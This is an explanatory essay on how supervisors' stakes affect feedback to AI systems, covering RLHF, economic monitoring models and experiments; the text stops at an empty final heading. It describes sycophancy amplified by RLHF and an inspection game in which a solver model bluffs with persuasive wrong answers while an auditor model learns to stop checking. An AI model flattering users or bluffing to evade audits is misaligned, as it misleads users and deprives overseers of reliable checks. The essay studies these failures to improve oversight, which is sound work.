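# Do supervisors with a stake in an AI system's output give better feedback?

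## What does it mean for a supervisor to have a stake in an AI system's output?

During training, people compare or grade an AI system's outputs, and the developer adjusts the system towards the ones they prefer. After release, users read its outputs and decide whether to act on them. A *supervisor* is anyone who makes either kind of judgement. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement". Supervisors differ in skill and patience, and also in what they stand to gain or lose from the output they are judging.

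Suppose an AI assistant writes a script that copies a company's customer records into a new database table and then deletes the old one. The script reads well and runs without an error message, but it skips every customer with no email address on file, so those records will be lost. Four people judge it: a paid rater, the engineer who will run it, a manager with a deadline, and an auditor who earns a fee for each error found.

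### Four kinds of stake

A *rater* is a person paid to judge AI outputs that they will not use. The rater compares the script with another version and picks the better one. They are paid the same whichever they pick, and they will never find out if the records disappear.

A supervisor has a *stake in use* if she will use the output and bears the loss if it is bad. For example, an engineer who plans to run an AI-written script tonight will spend the weekend restoring a backup if it loses data. A supervisor has a *stake in acceptance* if she gains when the output is approved, whether or not it is good. Suppose the engineer's manager promised a new customer table by Friday. Approving the script lets the manager keep that promise, even if customers are missing from the table, and the error may not come to light for months.

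The auditor has a *stake in accuracy*, which means that money or a score depends on reaching a correct verdict. Such a stake needs *ground truth*, a trusted answer to score the verdict against. The terms of the reward also need careful drafting. A fee per error, for example, pays the auditor nothing for correctly passing a sound script, and it gives him a reason to report doubtful errors unless someone confirms them.

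A supervisor can also have a *stake in the trained model*, meaning that she will live with the system her feedback shapes and so may want to steer it. Suppose the assistant has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the developer trains the next version on the clicks. The engineer's team will work with that version for years. She would like it to ask permission before deleting anything, so she might mark down even a flawless script that deletes without asking.

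Real people hold several of these stakes at once; the engineer, for example, also has a deadline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) ask their users to approve actions along the way, so the same person pursues a goal with the system and oversees it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct any unfairness in the software that ranks them. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Employers can also give supervisors a stake in accepting outputs without meaning to. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists productivity targets that reward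 staff for accepting AI outputs quickly as one of the organisational pressures that undermine oversight.

### How ratings become habits of a model

Clicks like the engineer's can be used in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. OpenAI set out the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for a language model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine answers to the same request; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives an answer to a request a single score, which is high if people would probably like the answer. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them in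 place of the contractors, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

Those contractors had no stake in the output as users. The paper acknowledges that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts", and a labeler who sees only the text of a request may misread what its writer wanted.

RLHF has since become one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes it alongside a newer technique that takes its reward from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Human preferences are used where no such check exists, and the reward is then, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective".

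A small fault in a proxy can do a lot of damage. In the usual reward model, a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts a difference in scores into a probability. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if the model originally gave answer y with probability p(y), ideal training gives it a probability proportional to p(y) · e^(β·r(y)), where β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward.

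In an example with invented numbers, users ask questions that contain a false belief, and the model goes along with the belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another, training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power β. At β = 5 that factor is about 7.6, and the model now agrees with the false belief in roughly 65% of its answers. At β = 10 it agrees in about 94%, a much stronger lean toward agreement than any of the raters had.

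This habit is called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear rather than what is true or useful. The same mechanism would amplify any other fault that raters reward, provided the model already commits it. Shapira and colleagues explain that this kind of training reweights what the model already does, so it can't amplify a fault that never occurs.

The kind of error matters as much as the amount. If some raters click at random, the 60% in the example moves towards 50%, the gap in scores narrows, and the model learns more slowly. A bias that many raters share can turn a preference for true answers into a preference for false ones, which random clicking alone cannot do. Inattentive raters seldom choose at random. A tired supervisor, as Mitchell and colleagues describe, may accept any fluent rationale. A system trained on such approvals can drift towards confident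 summaries that are easy to skim.

### Approving an output and training a model

The engineer protects her own table by refusing to run the script. If she also clicks thumbs-down, she slightly changes a model that thousands of other people use, and they get almost all of the benefit. Gaube and colleagues make the same distinction in hospitals. They call it real-time oversight when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, and systemic oversight when a system designer watches for faults across many cases and eventually retrains the system.

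A single click may both decide whether an output gets used and grade its quality, and then the developer has to guess what it meant. An approval often means that the output was good enough given the time available. An engineer might run a clumsy script because she can tidy up afterwards, or throw away an excellent one because the project changed. Both decisions are sensible, but they are misleading as grades for the script. A person with a stake in using the outputs can therefore make very good choices about them and still leave behind poor training data. This is a reason to ask whether a piece of evidence measures the quality of a supervisor's choices or the quality of the training data they produce.

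Feedback also differs in timing. The approval and the click usually come before anyone knows how the move affected the customers. If the engineer rates the output a month later, after the complaints arrive, that rating is *hindsight feedback*, which means feedback given once the consequences of an output are known.

### When people cannot easily check the work

A careful reader can find the flaw in a forty-line script. But if the assistant rewrites the company's whole database system overnight in thirty thousand lines, the engineer cannot read it all by morning, even though she still bears the loss if it fails.

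*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a gap between two signals. A developer would like to reward an AI system according to how happy a user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail, but can only check something closer to whether the user seems happy at first sight for every training example. Later writers put more weight on whether people are able to judge the work than on how long judging takes. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the task as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of judging AI work that an unaided person cannot judge well or quickly enough.

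Most of these methods use AI to help the judge. One model may point out flaws in another's work or break a large job into pieces that a person can check. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) gives the common premise that evaluating work should be easier than producing it. The database script fits that premise. The skipped customers are hard to notice, but once a critic points out the line that skips them, the engineer can confirm the fault in a minute.

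It is less clear how widely the premise holds. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) leaves open whether the leading proposals work for fuzzy research tasks, where even experts struggle to say what a good result is. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols in production. Even if they work, people will not review everything. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects human oversight to remain too expensive for every action of a powerful system, and describes handing most of it to cheaper AI judges, which leaves fewer human verdicts and makes each one matter more.

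People who get help from an AI can fall into *over-reliance*, which means accepting its output or advice when it is wrong and their own judgement would have been better. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes despite knowing enough to act differently. They treat over-reliance as a behaviour and trust as a feeling. An engineer may distrust the assistant, for example, but run its script anyway because it is late. Under-reliance is the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well without ever distinguishing good outputs from bad ones.

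### Stake and expertise

If the engineer catches the flaw and the rater misses it, the reason could be her stake or her knowledge of databases, which he may lack. People who depend on a kind of work have usually learned to do it, so a simple comparison of users with hired raters cannot separate the effect of stake from the effect of skill.

In practice, people can have the skill to judge an output without having a stake in it, and vice versa. A database consultant on a flat fee has the skill but no stake, while a sales clerk whose commission depends on the customer list has a stake but cannot read the script. Bowman and colleagues make a similar separation in an experimental design where non-expert participants are willing to do the job properly but lack some crucial knowledge, and experts who have both the knowledge and the good faith grade the result at the end. Sterz and colleagues also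 treat an overseer's competence and intentions as separate.

Local knowledge is another confounder. The engineer may know that the company's oldest customers signed up by post and never gave an email address. This knowledge is neither general expertise nor a stake, though it often comes with being the user. A fair test of a stake's effect would have to hold skill and local knowledge fixed, ideally by randomly assigning who has a stake.

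### Four conditions for good feedback

For a supervisor's feedback to be worth having, four things must hold:

1. The supervisor makes the effort to check.
2. The supervisor can see the flaw, given that effort.
3. The supervisor judges what he or she sees without bias.
4. The supervisor reports the judgement truthfully.

A failure in any one of these is enough to spoil the result. Sterz and colleagues give a similar list, requiring that an overseer have the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Their knowledge requirement is close to seeing the flaw, while "fitting intentions" covers effort, fairness and honesty. Those three are worth separating when studying stakes, because the same incentive can strengthen one and weaken another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*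 (2023) distinguishes effort from the ability to see flaws, classing mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable and people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks as fundamental.

A stake most directly affects effort. The engineer has a reason to read the whole script that the rater lacks, although whether reading it is worth her time depends on how long it takes and how likely she is to find a problem. A stake does little to improve a supervisor's ability to spot problems, except by increasing effort. Fear of losing a weekend won't enable the sales clerk to read code. A stake may also distort how supervisors judge the output or report their judgment. The manager might study the script closely and still convince himself that the skipped rows don't matter, which is bias, or he might recognize that they matter and approve the script anyway, which is misreporting. The auditor's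 fee gives him a reason to search hard but also tempts him to report trivial issues as errors. The engineer who wants a more cautious assistant can read the script carefully, see that it is sound, judge it fairly, and still click thumbs-down.

Accountability can both help and harm oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must justify their conduct may pay closer attention. They add that if overriding the system means filing a report, a supervisor who fears having no good explanation may let the output stand. The rater on a flat fee has no such worry. The outcome doesn't bias his verdict, but it also gives him no reason to read as far as the line that drops the customers.

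## When should a stake make a supervisor check harder?

The rater on a flat fee is an example of a problem that economists have argued about for half a century. In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz published a theory of why firms have bosses. When two men load heavy crates onto a truck together, nobody can tell from the full truck how hard each of them lifted, so each has a reason to slack and someone has to watch them. But the watcher can slack too, so Alchian and Demsetz asked who would monitor the monitor.

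Their answer was to let the monitor keep whatever is left of the team's earnings after paying everyone else. Economists call such a person the *residual claimant*. She loses her own money if she lets the team slack, so nobody needs to watch her. The engineer with the database script would be a residual claimant if she owned the company. Every lost customer would then cost her money, so her stake in use would be as large as possible.

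### Ownership and its alternatives

A monitor can have a stake in accuracy without a share in the profits. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, imagines a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If Ann pays a flat wage, Bob has no reason to count, and if she pays a bonus for mismatches, he will report one without counting. Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. Bob then earns his wage on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count to know what to report. Companies that buy ratings do something similar when they mix in questions whose answers they already know.

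Rahman also argues that an owner can be a worse monitor than an employee. Suppose an owner must pay a worker for effort only if she confirms it. Once the work is done, she saves money by not confirming it. Full ownership gives her a reason to care about the result, but in this case it also gives her a reason to withhold a true report.

Bonuses can also misdirect effort when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect these teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover. In their model, a worker divides attention among tasks, and more attention to one task makes it harder to attend to the others. Suppose that nobody can measure one part of the job, and that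 the whole job is worthless if the worker ignores that part. Any bonus for the measurable part then draws all the worker's attention to it, so the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who does not mind risk.

An employer can easily count how many AI outputs a reviewer checks in an hour, but usually can't count the errors she misses. If her pay rises with the number of reviews, she'll shift her attention from finding errors to finishing more reviews. A flat fee may therefore be the best contract available when nobody can score her verdicts. This conclusion assumes, as Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly do, that people will do a certain amount of work without extra reward.

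Ownership avoids the measurement problem because an owner bears the consequences of her work whether or not anyone measures them. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, where a franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales and the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically has no explicit incentive pay. But ownership works only if the benefit can be transferred to the worker, and they note that making a worker the residual claimant is infeasible when the benefit is too poorly observed. If a rater's careful comparison improves a model slightly for a million users, no one can identify that improvement and pay the rater its value.

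### How long is it worth checking?

How much a stake should change a supervisor's behaviour depends on how often the AI makes mistakes, how much loss they cause and how fast she can find them. A simple model combines these. Suppose an output contains a serious error with probability q. If the supervisor misses it, the error causes a loss L, of which she bears a share s. Each minute she spends checking is worth c to her, which may be a wage or the value of other work. If there is an error, the probability that she still hasn't found it after e minutes is exp(−ke), where exp is the exponential function and k measures how quickly she finds errors. At k = 0.1, she finds roughly a tenth of the remaining errors in each extra minute.

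Her expected cost is the loss she expects to bear plus the cost of her time:

s·q·L·exp(−ke) + c·e

One more minute reduces her expected loss by k·s·q·L·exp(−ke) and costs her c. She should keep going while the saving is larger than the cost, and stop when the two are equal. Solving for e gives

e* = (1/k) · ln(s·q·L·k / c)

If s·q·L·k is no larger than c, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and she should approve the output unread.

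The table shows some cases with invented numbers: k = 0.1, a loss of $1,000 per error and a cost of $1 per minute.

| Chance of an error | Supervisor's share of the loss | Minutes of checking | Errors missed | Expected uncaught loss per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 23 | 10% | $10 |
| 10% | 20% | 7 | 50% | $50 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 100% | $100 |
| 1% | 100% | 0 | 100% | $10 |

In the model, with a 10% error rate, a supervisor who bears the whole loss checks for 23 minutes. One who bears a fifth of the loss checks for 7 minutes and misses half of the errors, and one who bears a tenth does not check at all. A small stake can therefore have no effect on effort, so a study comparing people with no stake to people with a small one might find no difference even if the model were right.

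In the last row the AI makes a tenth as many errors and the full owner has stopped checking, but the expected uncaught loss is still $10 per output. At an error rate of 5% she would check for 16 minutes and miss 20% of the errors, which again leaves $10. Whenever checking is worth her time, the uncaught loss is c/(sk), which doesn't depend on the error rate q or the loss per error L. Another minute of checking removes a fraction k of the remaining expected loss, and she gains a share s of that reduction. She stops when this gain falls to c, the cost of the minute, and the remaining loss is then c/(sk). If errors are more frequent or more costly, she takes longer to reach that point. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% therefore saves this owner $23 worth of time per output but doesn't make the outputs she uses any safer. The uncaught loss starts to fall only when the error rate drops below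 1%.

Losses to other people don't affect how long the engineer checks. Suppose an error in the script costs her $1,000 and costs her customers another $9,000. She checks for 23 minutes, just as she would if the customers lost nothing. A person who bore the whole $10,000 would check for 46 minutes, which would cut the share of errors missed from 10% to 1% and the expected harm per output from $100 to $10. In general, a supervisor who bears a share s of the loss stops (1/k)·ln(1/s) minutes earlier than would be best for everyone combined. Conscience, professional pride or fear of a lawsuit could close part of this gap, but the model includes them only if they raise her share of the loss.

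Dividing the loss among several supervisors has a similar effect. If five engineers each bear a fifth of the loss, and a minute's reading is equally useful whoever does it, they will read for a total of 7 minutes, compared with 23 for a single owner, because each relies on the others.

The share is smallest for feedback that trains a model. Other users get nearly all the benefit of the engineer's thumbs-down, so her own share is so close to zero that, under the formula, the click gives her no reason to check the script. Her click may still be informative, because she has read the script carefully to protect herself. If she reads it only closely enough to decide whether to run it, her feedback to the developer reflects only that much care.

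Skill can look just like a stake, because the uncaught loss is c/(sk) and halves if a supervisor either finds errors twice as fast or bears twice the share. A full owner with k = 0.2 checks for only 15 minutes and misses 5% of the errors. With k = 0.01 and a 10% error rate, a full owner does not check at all, because a minute of her reading finds so little. The sales clerk who cannot read code is in this position. Experts' time is expensive, though, and if the engineer finds errors twice as fast as a rater but costs twice as much per minute, the two effects cancel.

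Employers can also get more checking by reducing c, which doesn't require measuring the supervisor's verdicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it. If the manager relaxes the Friday deadline and c falls from $1 to 50 cents a minute, an engineer with full ownership checks for 30 minutes instead of 23.

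### When the AI adapts to the checking

The analysis so far assumes that the AI's error rate is fixed, but in training it depends partly on what supervisors reward or fail to notice. Economists studying crime faced the same complication. In Gary Becker's 1968 model, an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability and severity of punishment. Later models added police who also respond to incentives and prefer not to spend time inspecting honest people.

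*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this *inspection game* to two AI models. A *solver* answers a request either honestly or with a bluff, which is a persuasive but wrong answer. An *auditor* decides whether to send the answer for a full check, which in the basic version always gives the right verdict. Here, a model has an incentive to do something when training makes that behaviour more likely, so neither model needs to reason about rewards or intend anything.

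The solver earns r_A if its answer passes the check or isn't checked, and a lower reward, r_M, if the check exposes a bluff. Bluffing also brings an extra gain, Ω, which stands for anything in ordinary training that already favours persuasive wrong answers, such as raters who prefer agreement. The auditor earns r_catch for exposing a bluff, and loses r_fp for challenging an honest answer and r_audit for each audit.

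Bluffing pays if Ω is greater than the probability of an audit times the gap r_A − r_M. Auditing pays if the probability of an honest answer is below (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp). As long as the gap is larger than Ω and a catch is worth more than an audit costs, the two models cannot both settle on one fixed behaviour. If the solver is always honest, audits only cost money and the auditor stops. Bluffing is then free, so the solver starts to bluff, which makes auditing worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, where each side varies its behaviour just enough to leave the other indifferent:

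- probability of an honest answer = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)
- probability of an audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

For example, let Ω be 1 and the gap between r_A and r_M be 4. Let the auditor gain 8 for a catch, lose 2 for a false alarm and lose 1 for each audit. The solver is then honest 70% of the time, and the auditor checks 25% of the answers. Uncaught bluffs make up 22.5% of all answers.

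If the developer punishes bluffing harder, so that the gap doubles to 8, the auditor checks half as often, 12.5% of the time, and the solver is still honest 70% of the time. Uncaught bluffs rise to about 26% of answers. If the developer instead keeps the solver's penalty the same and raises the reward for a catch from 8 to 18, the auditor still checks 25% of answers, but the solver is now honest 85% of the time. Uncaught bluffs fall to about 11% of answers.

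This happens because the auditor's payoffs determine how much bluffing it takes to make an audit worthwhile, and the solver's payoffs determine how much auditing it takes to make a bluff unprofitable. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, drew the same conclusion about criminals and the police. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. The result holds only if the solver's penalty doesn't affect the auditor's payoffs. If the auditor collected the fine, a larger fine would also increase the auditor's reward for catching a bluff, and the solver would be honest more often.

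A stake in use works like a reward for catches, since the supervisor saves s·L each time she stops an error. The solver in the example stops gaining from a bluff once she catches a quarter of them, which takes her just under three minutes in the checking model at k = 0.1. A full owner is willing to check for three minutes once about 1.3% of outputs are bluffs, and a supervisor who bears a fifth of the loss is willing to do so once about 6.7% are. Both therefore check for the same three minutes, and the difference in their stakes affects only the AI's error rate. Someone who compared only their checking times would wrongly conclude that the stake had no effect.

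A supervisor's stake can change how often the AI bluffs only if the AI is trained against her checking in particular. A developer usually trains one model on verdicts from thousands of people, so one engineer's stake barely changes how often the model bluffs. The error rate she faces depends mostly on other people's verdicts, so the fixed-q calculation is the better guide for her.

In laboratory inspection games, people only partly behave as theory predicts. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested whether harsher punishment leads to less inspection. Agarwal and colleagues, reviewing this line of work, report that it does, but that penalties also deter offenders more than the equilibrium predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, attribute the deterrence to people's limited strategic reasoning.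 Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, also found that fines deterred violations, though standard theory predicts this in their version of the game.

Training shifts a model towards whatever has recently earned reward, and the model does not anticipate its opponent either. Two models that learn this way may circle the mixed equilibrium without ever settling there, so Agarwal and colleagues judge a set of rewards by how the models behave after training with it.

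### An experiment with two coding models

Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 3,600 programming problems, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor read the program and either wrote a single test that a correct program would pass and this one would fail, or declined to object. The researchers then ran each program against a trusted set of tests to determine whether it was correct.

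They scored each outcome by how much a human overseer might value it: 1 for a correct program that the auditor let through, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for a refusal to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an uncaught error. A controller used these scores to choose which of eight sets of rewards the solver and auditor would train on. In each of 80 rounds, it picked a set, trained the solver and then the auditor for 75 steps each, and scored the outcomes on fresh problems. It favoured sets that had recently led to good outcomes but kept trying the others.

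The comparison runs used the same number of training steps. In one, the researchers trained the solver alone, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 for anything else. In another, they trained both models with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. In a third, they kept both models on the controller's default set of rewards throughout.

A sample counted as a hallucination if the solver submitted a wrong program. With the controller, the share of all samples that were hallucinations fell from 61.9% to 28.6% on held-out problems. It ended at 62.2% for the solver trained alone, 60.8% with the 0-or-1 rewards and 59.8% with the fixed default rewards. The controller's final rate was 52% lower than the lowest of these.

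Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. A solver can avoid errors simply by declining almost every problem. When Agarwal and colleagues gave a solver trained alone a small reward for declining, it declined 97.5% of the time and hallucinated in 1% of samples. The controller's solver was more selective. When the researchers forced it to answer the held-out problems it had declined, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% when it had to answer every problem. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, it submitted wrong programs 56.8% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained on 0-or-1 rewards. But it also declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and it scored worse on the overseer's scale than the original, untrained model.

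The run with fixed default rewards is the most directly relevant to supervisors. Partway through training, its auditor was declining to object 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that as the solver improved, the default rewards gave the auditor too little reason to keep inspecting. This matches the inspection game's prediction, but the solver was still wrong on about 60% of the held-out problems, so there were still many errors to catch. The reward table suggests a further cause. The auditor lost nothing by staying silent about a wrong program and earned 0.05 points by staying silent about a correct one, but it lost 2 points for writing an invalid test, twice what it could earn by catching an error. An auditor that often writes faulty tests is therefore safer staying silent at almost any solver error rate.

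To prevent this kind of collapse, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a trusted judge every answer the auditor flags, along with a random sample of the rest. The auditor would then be penalized for some of the errors it let through, much as Bob pays when he overlooks Ann's secret withdrawals.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the auditor's incentives, because the controller varied the solver's rewards as well. By the end, the controller rated all eight sets of rewards almost equally, so the run does not show which level of auditor reward is best. The researchers also trained each version only once. The experiment does show that rewards that look sensible can train an auditor to stop auditing. When people stop checking a system that seems reliable, boredom and misplaced trust may play a part, but a supervisor could also stop because checking is no longer worth the effort.

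### Knowing the error rate and seeing the flaw

The checking model assumes that the supervisor knows the error rate, q. Suppose q is 10% but the full owner believes it is 1%. She doesn't check, and she loses $100 per output on average. If she had known the true rate, she would have checked and lost $33, including the cost of her time. The opposite mistake costs much less. If she believes the rate is 10% when it is really 1%, she spends $23 worth of time to save $9. Her stake gives her a reason to find out the true rate, but she learns about errors mostly by checking. Once she stops, she hears only of errors that cause visible trouble, and the missing customers may take months to complain.

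Another assumption in the model is that enough reading will uncover any error. Suppose instead that half of the errors are invisible to her however long she looks. At a 10% error rate, the full owner now checks for 16 minutes instead of 23, because there are fewer errors she can find. The loss from uncaught errors rises from $10 to $60 per output. Errors she cannot see account for $50 of this, and no increase in her stake would reduce that part of the loss.

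In the inspection game, inaccurate checks also weaken deterrence. Agarwal and colleagues extend their model to such checks and find that an audit's deterrent effect is proportional to the share of bluffs the check flags minus the share of honest answers it wrongly flags. In the earlier example, auditing 25% of the answers with a perfect check was enough to make bluffing unprofitable. If the check flags 60% of bluffs and 10% of honest answers, the auditor has to examine 50%. If it flags only 30% of bluffs and still 10% of honest answers, the required rate is 125%, so training will favour bluffing even if the auditor examines every answer.

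## Does paying people for correct verdicts improve their feedback?

A rater who gets a bonus for correct answers has a stake in accuracy, like the auditor who is paid for each error he finds. Researchers have tested such bonuses for more than fifteen years, first on people who label data online and later on people who judge AI outputs or take advice from an AI.

In an early study, *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) offered workers on Amazon's online labour market different rates for sorting pictures and solving word puzzles. Workers offered higher rates did more tasks but did them no better. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate did not motivate them to take more care. But these workers earned money mostly by finishing tasks, so a higher rate gave them little reason to be careful.

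Payment for quality has a better record. But *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ho and colleagues (2015) found it improves work only on tasks that respond to effort. Effort probably helps when searching a long document for spelling mistakes, because someone who spends another ten minutes will find more of them, but it may not help with reading a single blurred word. In the checking model, a bonus makes people check for longer, which helps only if they find more errors in the extra time.

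Very large rewards do not remove this limit. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that tend to produce well-known errors of reasoning, such as ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. Some students earned nothing for a right answer, some earned a normal laboratory payment, and some could earn more than a month's income. The largest rewards made students spend about 40% longer on their answers, but the students kept using the same faulty method and their accuracy improved slightly or not at all.

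### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a bonus for people judging AI outputs. They took 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in answer to real users and asked raters whether each one was accurate. The raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They had no training in fact-checking but could search the web. Three trained fact-checkers had also judged every sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as ground truth.

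The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. The fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

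Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. A majority vote among several raters was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. When humans decided these 280 sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the 89.3% figure may be slightly too high.

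They then tried to help people with the hard sentences. One group of raters worked unaided, and nine other groups each saw a different selection of the AI's work. The groups averaged about 72 people. The table shows accuracy on the 280 hard sentences for three of the ten groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What raters saw | All hard sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
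|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67% | 71% | 61% |
| Search results and quotations | 73% | 79% | 64% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 70% | 86% | 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when it was right and very badly when it was wrong. It was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Showing raters only search results and quotations helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong, and it was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI often found useful material even when it drew the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who saw only the material had to draw their own conclusion. The quotations seem to have been essential, since a group that saw only search results did about as well as people with no help.

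Another group saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This is a simple form of debate with one speech per side. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, slightly but not significantly below the unaided group. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they gained nothing from it when it was right. They had twice as much text to read as in any other format, and many may have ignored it as a result. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue for a side.

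In a follow-up, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotations, and took a majority vote. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the easier sentences brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. People from the earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

### A bonus worth an hour's pay

Raters in three further groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. One group worked unaided, one saw search results and quotations, and one saw those plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

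Unaided raters with the bonus were right on 68.9% of the hard sentences, compared with 67.3% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were small. Given the standard error that Jain and colleagues report, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 8, so the experiment rules out a dramatic improvement in accuracy but not a useful one.

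On sentences that the AI misjudged, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. These raters never saw the AI's verdicts, so they can't have improved by resisting bad advice. Jain and colleagues interpret the gain as better work on harder sentences, since unaided people tend to struggle where the AI fails too. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and it was one of several comparisons. The figures also imply that accuracy on the other hard sentences fell by about a point.

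The bonus did not reduce over-reliance. Among raters who could earn it, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were much less accurate when the AI was wrong than those who worked unaided. The estimated effect corresponds to a drop in accuracy from 67% to roughly 40%. The bonus also did not improve accuracy among raters who saw search results and quotations, who were right 72.4% of the time with it and 73.3% without it.

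Raters with a bonus seem to have taken longer over each sentence, so the money probably made them try somewhat harder. The effect may have been small, because all raters earned an hourly wage, read an explanation of why the task mattered and were told that quality was more important than quantity. A rater in this position has less reason to rush than one paid per sentence.

The 80% rule also left many people with little chance of earning the bonus. Suppose a rater judges 14 sentences, about an hour's work, and has a 67% chance of being right on each. Her chance of reaching 80% is about 11%. If greater care raised her accuracy to 75%, her chance would rise to 28%, so an hour of extra care would earn her, on average, about a sixth of an hour's pay. Real raters had somewhat better odds because they also judged sentences on which the AI was more confident, but they could not tell how close they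 were to the threshold.

Practice may have helped far more than money. In a later round, when many of the raters had more experience, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, almost 7 points higher than before. The researchers did not assign experience at random, and better raters may have been more likely to return. Still, the gain suggests that many raters had lacked skill rather than motivation. Search results and quotations no longer gave these raters a significant advantage, and seeing the AI's full output and confidence level reduced their accuracy to 70.0%.

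### When pay changes how people use advice

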